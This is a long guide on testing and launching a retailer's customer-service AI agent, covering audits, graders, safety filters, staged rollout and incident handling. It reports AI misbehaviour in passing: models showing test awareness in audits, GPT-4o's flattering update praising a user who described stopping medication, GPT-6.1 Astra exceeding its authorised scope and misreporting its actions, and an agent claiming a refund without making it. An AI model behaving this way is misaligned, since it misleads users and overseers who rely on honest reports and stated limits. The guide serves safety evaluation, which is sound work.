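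Petri 2.0 used a less resource-intensive approach, in which a separate model checks each of the auditor's messages and sends it back for a rewrite if it looks implausible. Together with better seed instructions, this cut the rate at which Claude models showed test awareness by a median of 47.3%. However, some models no longer detected the opportunity to misbehave, because mundane material now surrounded it. A clean result can therefore mean either that the agent declined to misbehave or that it never detected the opportunity, and somebody has to read enough transcripts to know which.

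*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that the context an automated auditor receives can affect what it elicits, so the retailer shouldn't rely on a single briefing. It could give the auditor sample chats and the returns policy along with the seed instruction in half its audits, and the seed instruction alone in the other half.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) combines audits with replay. Each audit continues a real, harmless coding session, which supplies realistic detail that an auditor would struggle to invent. A retailer can do the same by replaying the first four messages of a real complaint from last year's transcripts, then having a simulated customer take over and become steadily harder to please.

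### Testing the whole product

The test should run the whole agent, with its real system prompt, document search, tools, filters and sampling settings, rather than the underlying model alone. Scale AI's speakers similarly say that tools, memory and private data give an application more ways to fail than its model has.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave auditors real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The share of comparisons in which the audit looked more realistic than real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of cheating the auditors found didn't change significantly, so realism doesn't always change an audit's result, but it does give readers more reason to believe that result.

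*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Petri 3.0 came out in May 2026, when Anthropic transferred the project to an independent non-profit. Version 3.0 includes an add-on called Dish, which runs a test with the product's actual system prompt and surrounding software. A related tool, Bloom, examines a single behaviour in more depth. Petri's current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, describes over 170 built-in seed instructions.

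Tests mustn't take real actions through the agent's tools, such as refunding money. When OpenAI replayed about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions with an unreleased model, it had another model simulate the tool results so that the unreleased model couldn't act on live systems. At first, a model comparing the real and simulated versions mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only access to online services. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

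The returns agent has only four tools, so the retailer can build a sandbox, a copy of the real systems in which nothing has outside effects. The sandbox contains invented customers and orders. The refund software applies its normal caps and records each payment without making it, and emails go to a mailbox that only testers can read. The testers also need a way to cause faults on purpose, such as a lookup that takes two minutes or returns the wrong order. Staff who receive transferred chats should know when a test is running, so that they don't worry about an invented customer.

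For every test, the retailer should store the model's original reply, the reply after filtering, the documents the search found and each tool action. If a filter blocks an insult, the customer doesn't see it, but the model still produced it, and a change to the filter could let the next one through. Reviewers need the tool record to find failures that aren't visible in the text, such as the agent writing "Your refund is on its way" without calling the refund tool.

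### A test plan for the returns agent

This plan assumes the retailer has a year of staff transcripts. It prices generating and grading a reply at half a penny, as before, and each message from a simulated customer at another half-penny. Human testers cost £20 an hour and spend ten minutes on each conversation. The £2 for an audit is a guess.

| Test | Amount | Assumed cost | Result that stops the launch |
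|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to real customer messages | 780,000 replies | £3,900 | More than three rude replies, or more than two that insult or give unsafe handling advice |
| Ordinary conversations with simulated customers | 5,000 conversations | £400 | Any serious failure that comes back when staff replay the conversation |
| Odd situations, except distress | 7 kinds × 60 situations × 20 runs = 8,400 conversations | £1,300 | The same |
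| Messages from people in distress | 200 messages | Mostly staff time | More than four that the software doesn't hand to a person |
| Automated audits | 300 audits | £600 | Any serious failure without a fix |
| Human testers | 600 conversations | £2,000 | The same |

The total is about £8,200, without the time people spend writing situations and reading results. That reading will probably cost more than the computing.

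For the first row, the retailer samples about one in 75 customer messages from the whole year, so that long conversations and busy months are represented proportionally. If it finds three or fewer rude replies in 780,000, it can rule out a rudeness rate above its limit of 1 in 100,000, at least for traffic like last year's.

The same test can't confirm the limit of one in a million for insults and unsafe handling advice. Even if no such replies appear, it rules out only rates above about 1 in 260,000. One such reply doesn't prove that the agent exceeds the limit, because an agent exactly at the limit would have about a 54% chance of producing at least one. It would have less than a 5% chance of producing three or more, so the third stops the launch. Every such reply still needs an investigation.

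A larger sample reduces only the error from chance. The retailer could pay £15,000 for 3 million replies and, if all were clean, claim to have met the limit, but this wouldn't make the staff transcripts more like conversations with an agent. OpenAI's forecasts were also sometimes wrong by far more than sampling could explain. The extra money is better spent on reading transcripts and watching the first weeks of real use.

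In the odd set, running one situation 20 times gives a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs one time in seven. Twenty runs of a single situation will often miss rarer failures, but 1,200 runs of each kind give them more chances to appear. Assuming 60 replies each, the 60 very long chats make up more than half of this row's cost.

People with suitable training should write the messages from customers in distress, and many should be indirect, since direct ones are the easiest for software to catch. If the software hands over at least 196 of the 200 messages, the retailer can rule out a miss rate above 1 in 20 for messages like these. The test should also include ordinary jokes and condolences, to count how often the software interrupts conversations unnecessarily.

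The order of work affects how the final results can be interpreted. The human testing and audits come first because they find faults that change the design. Staff then fix the agent using half of the unusual situations and a practice sample of 50,000 real messages. The team sets aside the other half of the situations and a fresh sample of 780,000 messages until it believes it has finished.

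## Graders and filters, and the errors they make

The largest test in the retailer's plan produces 780,000 replies. One person judging two a minute would need 6,500 hours, so a model has to do most of the grading. The agent's filters can use the same kind of model. Both graders and filters make mistakes, and when harmful replies are rare, even a low error rate can produce more mistakes than there are harmful replies.

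### How a model grades a reply

The grader receives a conversation, a written definition of one harm, and a few examples of replies that do and don't meet that definition. It returns a score, and the testers choose the threshold at which a reply counts as harmful. Angell and colleagues, for example, set theirs at 0.75, so a reply counted as harmful if it got either of the top two of the grader's five possible scores.

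A lower threshold catches more harmful replies and raises more false alarms. The figures below are invented, but any grader involves a similar trade.

| Threshold | Caught, out of 100 harmful replies | False alarms per million harmless replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96 | 30,000 |
| 0.75 | 90 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 70 | 1,000 |

Williams and colleagues gave their grader separate instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and had it label only the last reply in each conversation. They used the same graders after release, so any consistent mistakes would have affected the forecast and the real rate in much the same way.

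A grader can also describe a failure correctly without anyone acting on it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) is a company's study of its own ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. People confirmed 23 defects in a batch of 100 test conversations, but the automated pass/fail check flagged none of them.

The grader's notes help explain why. Across 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about the shopping cart or the order confirmation. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it recorded 113 of those 114 conversations as brand voice failures. The pass-or-fail check didn't use the scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The retailer can check for this problem by adding a few known failures to its test results and confirming that each one stops the launch.

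### Checking the grader against people

To measure a grader's errors, people label a sample of replies without seeing the grader's verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that it leaves unflagged. Overall agreement is a poor substitute for either, because if one reply in 10,000 is harmful, a grader that never flags anything still matches the human labels 99.99% of the time.

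*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a milder version of this problem. On one set of rated chatbot replies, always predicting the same rating matched the human label 60.0% of the time, more often than six of the seven grading setups tested.

Measuring the grader's sensitivity requires harmful examples, which are scarce. The retailer can collect failures from its odd test set and write others. If the grader flags 90 of 100 such examples, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 82% to 95%. Written examples may be more obvious than real failures, so the grader's sensitivity to real failures could be lower.

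People also disagree about labels. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used five language models to produce the official labels for its multilingual safety tests, and kept only cases on which at least four agreed. When people labelled a sample of the tests, their labels matched the official ones 81.6% of the time on average.

Rao and Callison-Burch report the cases on which all the human raters agreed separately from those on which they disagreed. Suppose the retailer's staff label 400 replies, agree on 340 and disagree on 60. The grader matches the staff on 330 of the 340 and the majority on 33 of the 60. Its overall score is 91%, but 27 of its 37 apparent mistakes are on replies the staff disagreed about. Replacing the grader won't help much with those. Somebody needs to decide whether "As I said" is rude, add the decision to the definition, and have both the staff and the grader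 label the replies again.

### A million replies with 100 failures

Suppose the agent writes 1,000,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful. The grader catches 90% of the harmful replies (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (a specificity of 99%).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

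The grader flags 1.0089% of replies, about a hundred times the true failure rate of 0.01%, and fewer than 1% of the flagged replies are harmful. A manager who took the flagged share as the failure rate would reject an agent because of flags that were nearly all grader errors.

A standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, corrects for both kinds of error:

failure rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

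In this example it gives (0.010089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.000089 ÷ 0.89 = 0.0001, which is exactly right, but only because the example uses the exact specificity. In practice, the retailer has to estimate the specificity from replies that people have labelled harmless. Out of 1,000 such replies, the grader should wrongly flag about ten, but it could easily flag nine or eleven by chance.

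| False alarms in 1,000 harmless replies | Measured specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99.1% | 1 in 820 |
| 10 | 99.0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 11 | 98.9% | Below zero |

If the retailer counted one fewer false alarm when measuring the false-alarm rate, the estimate would be 12 times too high. With one more, it would be negative, which is impossible. The formula subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flagged share, and the two are nearly equal, so a small error in either can be much larger than the difference between them. An error in sensitivity matters far less. Measuring it as 80% instead of 90% would raise the estimate by only 13%.

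Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a way to calculate this uncertainty. For an ordinary accuracy score, about 200 human-labelled examples can be enough for a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide. For a rare failure in a very large test, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity, and their formula reduces to

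standard error ≈ √(specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ m) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where m is the number of replies that people have labelled harmless. To get a standard error of half the failure rate in this example, the retailer would need m to be about 5 million. People would have to label five times as many replies as the grader did.

Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a grader that correctly rejected 91 of 94 negative examples, so any flagged share below 3.2% becomes an estimate of zero. Readers of a safety review could take that zero as evidence that the agent never fails.

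The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate on every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had one model grade two others' answers to biology questions. The denominator of the correction formula, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses, was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Fiedler also found a case in which using the same error rates for two models made the better one look clearly worse. The retailer should therefore check its grader again whenever the provider changes the underlying model.

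A careful grader with a narrow definition probably has a false-alarm rate below 1%. Williams and colleagues' grader flagged 3.7 GPT-5.4 replies per 100,000 for self-harm content. That figure includes any false alarms, so the grader's false-alarm rate can't have been much higher. If insults occurred at the retailer's limit of 1 per million, even a grader this good could produce up to 37 false alarms for each real insult, but people can easily read 38 replies.

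### Reading the flagged replies

The remedy is to remove most of the false alarms with a second grader, then have people read the replies that remain. The second grader should require clearer evidence of harm than the first. If it keeps 95% of the 90 real failures and 2% of the 9,999 false alarms, about 86 real failures and 200 false alarms remain, which one person can read in under two and a half hours.

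The second grader may do much worse than that, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the most confident errors of Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of written answers. Three general-purpose language models repeated Jev's wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to one of these models improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader.

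*PGuard* (2026), a report from Alibaba on its own filter, gives a more encouraging result. The filter flagged 0.215% of replies to a set of harmless instructions, and a second model that reasons before answering cut this to 0.056%, or about a quarter as many false alarms. In the example, the same reduction would leave about 2,600 replies for people to read, which would take nearly 22 hours at two a minute. This is still manageable, and it avoids the unstable subtraction because people remove the false alarms. If they confirm 86 failures, the retailer divides by the share of failures that both graders should have flagged, 0.90 × 0.95, and gets about 100.

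A second grader can't recover failures that the first one missed, so the retailer also needs people to read a random sample of unflagged replies. In the example, only 10 of 989,911 unflagged replies are harmful. A sample of 3,000 has a 97% chance of containing none of them, and a sample with no harmful replies can only show that the grader missed no more than about 990 failures. Sampling is mainly useful for detecting large groups of missed failures, such as when a grader almost never flags insults in Welsh.

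A sample is more informative if more of it comes from suspicious replies. Suppose 8 of the 10 missed failures are among 4,000 replies that scored just below the threshold. If people read a random quarter of those 4,000, they will find two failures on average, each representing four in the whole group. They should also read some replies with much lower scores, because the grader may have given a failure a very low score. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that samples this way to measure content that breaks a platform's rules. It recommends continually checking the model's labels against human judgement, because the model, the content and the rules can all change.

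### Filters that miss the same cases

An input filter checks the customer's message, and an output filter checks the agent's reply. An input filter can recognise someone in distress before the agent answers. It can't do much when the agent answers a polite question about a kettle with an insult, because the question is harmless. The output filter therefore has to catch most of the failures in ordinary use.

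Suppose the agent fails once in 10,000 replies and the output filter misses 10% of harmful replies. A harmful reply then gets through once in every 100,000 replies, or 1.6 times a day for the retailer instead of 16. But the 10% may have been measured on obvious insults and plain English. If the filter misses 40% of the odd cases that cause the agent to fail, a harmful reply gets through once in every 25,000 replies, or 6.4 times a day. That is still fewer than 16, but four times as many as the retailer expected.

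The agent and its filter are likely to make some of the same errors. For example, a garbled message in two languages may confuse both for the same reason. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share errors, especially if they come from the same developer, use the same base architecture or are individually accurate. A filter from a different developer should help, but Rao and Callison-Burch's graders came from several developers and still made many of the same mistakes.

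The retailer should test the filter on replies its own agent got wrong. If testing has produced 40 different failures and the filter misses 16, its estimated miss rate is 40%, with a 95% range of about 25% to 57%. This estimate is imprecise but far more relevant than a score on somebody else's test. The retailer should also use different models for the filter and the grader. If the same model did both jobs, the grader would tend to approve whatever the filter had let through, and the measured failure rate after filtering would be close to zero even if customers received many insults.

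### How current filters perform

Developers offer safeguard models, language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The table combines three sets of 2026 results, each based on different material. The first column comes from *PGuard*'s test on replies in the public WildChat conversations. The next two come from *LongGuard*, in which Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short pieces of harmful text in Wikipedia passages. The last comes from Zhao and colleagues' results on borderline replies in 13 language settings.

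| Safeguard model | Everyday replies blocked | Harmful text caught in 256 words | Harmful text caught in about 33,000 words | Borderline harmful replies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 1.4% | 86% | 0.1% | Not tested |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 3.9% | 88% | 33% | 3% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 4.2% | 83% | 32% | Not tested |
| PolyGuard 7B | 10.4% | 92% | 50% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Not tested | 56% | 7% | 3% |
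| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Not tested | 84% | 69% | 44% |

(The first three figures for Qwen3Guard are for its strict mode.)

Some of the blocked WildChat replies may have been harmful, so the first column probably overstates the false blocks. On Alpaca, a set of simple and mostly harmless instructions, six separate safeguard models blocked between 0.12% and 1.48% of replies. Even these lower rates would mean about 190 to 2,400 blocked replies a day at the returns desk.

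Graders and filters make more mistakes on harmless wording that resembles something dangerous. On XSTest, a set of questions that tests for this, WildGuard wrongly flagged 1.1% of the harmless questions and Qwen3Guard-Gen flagged 12.9%. A customer who asks how to kill the power to a toaster could be wrongly flagged for the same reason.

Zhao and colleagues made the replies in the last column difficult on purpose. They extracted rules from AI regulations and similar official documents, wrote requests that hid violations in professional language, and had a model answer them. A returns desk won't get many such cases. Still, a filter's score on obvious harm is a poor guide to how it handles subtle harm. gpt-oss-safeguard, which received the relevant rule with each case, caught 94% of plainly harmful requests but only 44% of the harmful replies. It also wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless requests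 that closely resembled the plainly harmful ones.

None of the 13 language settings was Welsh. The choice of model matters even for languages that researchers have tested. On a set of replies in 17 languages, *PGuard* gives WildGuard an F1 score of 0.65 and YuFeng-XGuard 0.79. F1 combines the share of harmful replies caught with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The retailer has to run its own Welsh test, preferably with replies that Welsh speakers have written or checked.

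In Chen and colleagues' experiment with 15 safeguard setups, the share of harmful text caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest passages. When they filled the whole passage with copies of the harmful text, the share fell by only 18 points, so most of the loss came from the harmless material around the harmful part. Wikipedia articles differ from customer chats, and most returns conversations are far shorter than 33,000 words. But some models already caught much less at 1,000 words, where Llama Guard 4 had fallen from 56% to 25%.

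Splitting the text into chunks and checking each one restored much of the performance. The retailer's equivalent is to check each new reply with only the last message or two, but this can miss harm that depends on the whole conversation. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test conversations, a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy, and then told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A cheerful confirmation looks harmless without the cart's contents. The retailer therefore needs one check that uses only the latest messages to catch insults and dangerous advice, and another that compares the reply with the order, the earlier messages and the tool results.

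### What a strict filter costs

A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of the retailer's replies blocks 1,600 harmless replies a day. If the mistakes are independent, about 8% of eight-reply conversations contain at least one. If insults occur at the retailer's limit of one per million replies and the filter catches 90% of them, it blocks about 11,000 harmless replies for every insult it stops, and few managers would keep it running for long.

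A strict filter makes more sense on a narrow part of the traffic. Suppose one reply in 500, or 320 a day, mentions a battery. A filter that runs only on those replies and wrongly blocks 5% of them would block 16 a day by mistake, and staff could check them all. The retailer can then use a higher threshold for everything else. *PGuard* describes a system that allows a separate threshold for each category of harm, and an operator can get a similar effect with several simple filters.

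Filters also add delay and expense. In *PGuard*'s comparison, running a second large model as a filter raised total computation to as much as 2.7 times that of the agent's model alone. Alibaba's filter instead uses numbers the agent's model already computes internally, and it slowed output by only about 1% to 2% on the largest model tested. A retailer that rents its model can't install such a filter itself, but it can ask whether the provider offers one.

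A badly designed filter can do the most harm to people in distress. If a customer writes about wanting to die, a filter that blocks every mention of suicide may block the agent's kind answer, or even the prepared message with the crisis line. The customer then reads "I can't help with that." The prepared message should bypass the output filter, since people have already approved it. Testers should send messages from people in distress through the complete system and read what appears on the screen, because a filter can score well on detecting these messages while the customer still gets a terrible reply.

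Filtering angry messages requires similar care. A customer who swears about a late parcel still needs help, so the input filter should let the message through, and the output filter should check that the agent's reply is polite.

### After a filter blocks a reply

Staff should write the replacement message in advance. It should not accuse the customer of breaking a rule, since the fault may be the agent's. "Sorry, I couldn't finish that answer. You can try again or talk to a colleague" is good enough for most cases.

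The replacement message must also agree with what the agent has already done. Suppose the agent approves a refund and then writes an insulting confirmation. If the filter replaces the confirmation with "Something went wrong", the customer may ask for the refund again. The software should check the tool record and add to the message that the refund has gone through.

After the filter blocks a reply, the software could ask the agent for a new one before showing any replacement. This works well if the insult was a rare chance result, but not if something in the conversation makes insults likely. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being hostile, two attempts will both be hostile 36% of the time, and each hostile reply is another one the filter could miss. One retry is reasonable for a tone problem, but a person should take over after dangerous advice or a second block.

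That person needs the conversation, the reason for the block and the record of completed actions, so that the customer doesn't have to start again. If 1,600 false blocks a day took five minutes each, staff would need about 133 hours a day to handle them. The retailer should calculate this workload before choosing the threshold, to make sure it has enough staff to answer the customers handed over.

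The filter will sometimes crash or take too long. If the software then sends replies unchecked, an agent that writes a harmful reply once in 10,000 goes back to sending 16 a day while the fault lasts. If the software sends nothing, customers can't get help. For the returns agent, the best compromise is to wait a few seconds, then offer a form with fixed choices for looking up an order or printing a label. The software also needs a simple way to show people in distress the crisis line that doesn't depend on the filter.

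Many chatbots display a reply while the model is still writing it, so a filter that checks only the finished reply acts after the customer has read most of it. *PGuard* tested how soon its filter could stop harmful replies. Of the harmful replies the filter detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text and 92.3% within the first fifth. Even early detection may be too late, because a tenth of a 100-word reply is ten words, which is long enough to include an insult such as "Get lost".

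Holding back a sentence or two until the filter has checked them reduces this risk, and returns-desk replies are short enough for the retailer to hold back in full. If harmful text does reach the screen, deleting it isn't enough, because the customer may already have read it. After bad advice about a battery, the next message should say "Please ignore my last message. Don't post a leaking battery."

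On the phone line, the software can check each sentence before turning it into speech, and check the next one while the caller listens. At 150 words a minute, a ten-word sentence takes four seconds to say, which is usually enough time for the check. If the filter finds a problem only after the agent has started speaking, the software should stop the audio and play a clear correction before transferring the call. If the audio just stopped, the caller would have half an instruction and wouldn't know it was wrong.

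## Launching in stages and handling reports

Good test results aren't enough to decide whether to launch, because the tests may not have covered an important fault. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, after the update had done well in testing. The company began withdrawing it four days later.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects replies that users reported. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

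OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the release in unusual detail. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

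Before launch, the company checked its models in four ways.

| Check | What it showed | Why it missed the flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good results | None tracked flattery |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Nothing that stopped the launch | They mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the model was slightly off | They worried about tone and style, and nobody named flattery |
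| A/B test, which gives a new version to a few users and compares the results | Users liked the update | People tend to like flattery |

A bigger A/B test wouldn't have helped. Training had rewarded replies that people liked, and the test measured the same thing, so a flattering model would do well in both. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch review.

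The update's metrics were good, but a few testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it because users had liked it, and now says that this was "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, the problem was clear from early usage and user feedback. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so many people had the flattering version for days even though OpenAI withdrew it fairly quickly.

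OpenAI promised to test for flattery and to let faults such as deception or a bad personality block a launch, even if the A/B results look good and the only evidence of a fault is testers' judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to announce small updates. It hadn't announced this update because it expected the change to be subtle. In July 2025 Georgetown Law pointed out that OpenAI hadn't published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone independent to verify them. The public also didn't know who had approved the update.

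### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* calls it a delay, while other outlets called it a cancellation.

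Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported its actions accurately. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) adds that the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, or tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. A returns agent with the same faults might approve a refund that needed a colleague's sign-off, or tell a customer it had made a refund when it hadn't.

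The decision shows that tests of a model's behaviour can now stop an OpenAI launch. It is weaker evidence that the company has kept its 2025 promise, because GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on measured tests, whereas the GPT-4o testers had only a feeling that something was wrong. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it would hold back a model that scored well but felt wrong to testers.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the outcome but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether its potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A returns agent is far less dangerous, but a retailer also judges its own product while wanting to launch it. A written record at least lets someone else check the reasoning later.

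### What the decision record should hold

In some safety-critical industries, companies write a safety case, a structured argument that connects each claim about risk to its evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for safety cases before a company continues a large training run, and says that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be difficult. The retailer's safety case can fit on two pages.

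| Entry | Example for the returns agent |
|---|---|
| Exact version | The underlying model, system prompt, documents, tools, filters and sampling settings |
| Rudeness (limit 1 in 100,000) | Three failures in 780,000 replies. Limit met for traffic like last year's |
| Insults and unsafe handling advice (limit 1 in 1,000,000) | No failures in 780,000 replies, which rules out only rates above 1 in 260,000. Limit not confirmed |
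| Encouragement of self-harm (limit 1 in 10,000,000) | Too rare to test directly. The software handed over 197 of 200 messages from people in distress |
| Known failures | Sometimes accepts a wrong deadline from a customer who insists. Staff approve late refunds until this is fixed |
| Dissent | A returns employee thinks the agent gives in too easily |
| Decision | The name of the person who decided, the date, the reasons, and what would lead to withdrawal |

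The record should include the words "not confirmed" even if they make the launch look less certain. If the agent produces an insult in the second week, the person in charge can then see that the tests never ruled this out.

Testers should write down their doubts before they see the scores, since good scores make a vague worry easy to dismiss. They can often turn the worry into a test. Suppose the employee's complaint concerns an updated version of the agent. Staff could write 200 conversations in which a pleasant customer insists on the wrong deadline, then run them on both versions, which would cost £32 at 8p a conversation. If the old version gives in 10 times and the new one 40 times, the employee was right.

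A company can respond to a worry with a short delay and a specific test without giving each tester a veto, so it can take worries seriously and still launch, even if somebody always feels uneasy. If the test finds nothing, the person in charge can launch and keep a record of the dissent. If nobody can think of a test and several experienced testers share the worry, waiting is probably the better choice. A few days' delay would have harmed OpenAI less than the withdrawal did.

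### A first week at 1% of traffic

A staged release gives the new version to a small share of customers first. The retailer could start with 1% of its traffic for a week, while its staff or the previous version handle the rest. At 160,000 replies a day, the new version would write 160,000 × 0.01 × 7 = 11,200 replies that week.

Suppose the agent has a fault that the tests missed and causes a harmful reply once in 10,000. The chance of at least one harmful reply in the first week is 1 − 0.9999^11,200, or about 67%. But the retailer learns of a harmful reply only if somebody notices it. If customers and staff notice 5% of them, the chance that the retailer learns of at least one that week is only about 5%.

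| Share of traffic for one week | Replies | Expected harmful replies | Chance of learning of one if people notice 5% | Chance if people notice 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11,200 | 1.1 | 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 112,000 | 11 | 43% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 560,000 | 56 | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| 100% | 1,120,000 | 112 | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |

Few or no complaints in the first week is therefore very weak evidence that the agent is safe, so the retailer should run its grader on every reply. If the grader catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, people will have about 112 false alarms to read that week, which takes under an hour. At 10% of traffic, reading the false alarms takes about nine hours. Beyond 10%, the retailer needs the second grader described earlier or many more readers.

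The first stage limits the damage from fairly common faults. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 replies would harm about one customer in the first week instead of 112. But if an agent produces insults at exactly the limit of one in a million replies, there is only about a 1% chance that an insult will appear in the first week's 11,200 replies, so that week can't confirm that the agent meets the limit.

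It also reveals almost nothing about people in crisis. If 2,400 of the retailer's conversations a year involve severe vulnerability, 1% of the traffic contains about one every two weeks, and the first week has a 63% chance of containing none. Before each stage, testers should send invented distress messages through the live system and check that a real employee receives them.

The software should choose the 1% at random from all customers and keep each customer on the same version throughout. If it gave the new version only to customers who write at night, the retailer couldn't tell whether a change in complaints came from the agent or the time of day. Volunteers can help at an even earlier stage, but they may forgive faults that would anger someone whose parcel is missing.

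### What to watch and when to withdraw

Confirmed failures matter most, and the retailer should decide in advance how many it will tolerate. It can apply strict rules in the first week because the old arrangements still handle 99% of the traffic.

| Confirmed event in the first week | Action |
|---|---|
| One encouragement of self-harm | Withdraw the new version at once |
| One insult or piece of unsafe handling advice | Withdraw it until staff understand the cause |
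| One person in distress who doesn't reach the prepared message and a member of staff | The same |
| Two rude replies | Stop widening access and investigate |
| Total refunds reach the daily cap | Block further refunds and check that day's refunds |

The rule for insults is strict because one insult in 11,200 replies is strong evidence of a problem. The exact 95% interval for the insult rate would start at about 1 in 442,000, which is more than twice the limit. Two rude replies are also strong evidence, because an agent at the limit for rudeness would produce two or more in the first week only about 0.6% of the time.

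These numbers have to change as traffic grows. At full traffic, an agent exactly at the limit for insults produces about 1.1 a week, so one insult no longer shows that the agent has exceeded the limit. Staff still investigate every insult, but four or more in a week would be a reasonable trigger, since an agent at the limit produces that many in less than 3% of weeks.

The retailer should also compare the new version with the old one on transfers to staff, blocked replies, the average refund, and repeat contacts within 72 hours. Some problems take longer to show. OpenAI said in its first statement about GPT-4o that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Longer-term evidence for the retailer includes whether the customer got the refund and whether the parcel reached the warehouse. The retailer should never widen access because of high ratings alone. Staff can also compare the grader's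 results with the pre-launch forecast, and they should explain a large gap in either direction.

The retailer needs to be able to withdraw the agent quickly, including at night. If the agent fails once in 10,000 replies, taking 24 hours to withdraw it at full traffic allows another 16 harmful replies. The retailer needs a switch that replaces the open chat box with the form, and at least two people at any hour who can use it without asking permission. It should test the switch before launch. It should also ask how long the provider will keep the previous model available, since it may not be able to go back to that model.

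### When the product changes

In February 2026, customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths reported that its AI assistant, Olive, had started talking about its mother. RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026) quotes a caller who gave a date of birth and was told that Olive's mother was born in the same year. Another customer complained of fake typing sounds.

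A new underlying model looked like the obvious cause. A month earlier, Woolworths had announced a version of Olive based on Google's Gemini. The University of Sydney's *Do Woolworths shoppers want Google AI adding items to buy?* (2026) reports that this version would increasingly fill shopping baskets by itself if customers gave permission. The AI Incident Database's heading for the case includes the words "After Gemini Upgrade".

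But Woolworths said that a team member had written the birthday lines several years earlier, and that the company had now removed them. In the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026), Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, suggests that anything resembling a birthdate probably triggered a "fun fact" from an old set of scripted responses. The timing is also unclear, because CX Today's *Woolworths “Angry Mother” AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses* (2026) describes Olive as upgraded in January but expects the customer rollout to begin later in the year.

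The case therefore doesn't show that a new model caused the remarks. It is still a reason to review the whole product when the model changes, because old scripts, documents and instructions stay in place, and nobody may have looked at them for years. A tester who gave the complete phone system a date of birth would probably have heard about the mother before customers did. Running the same tests before and after the change would also show which faults were new.

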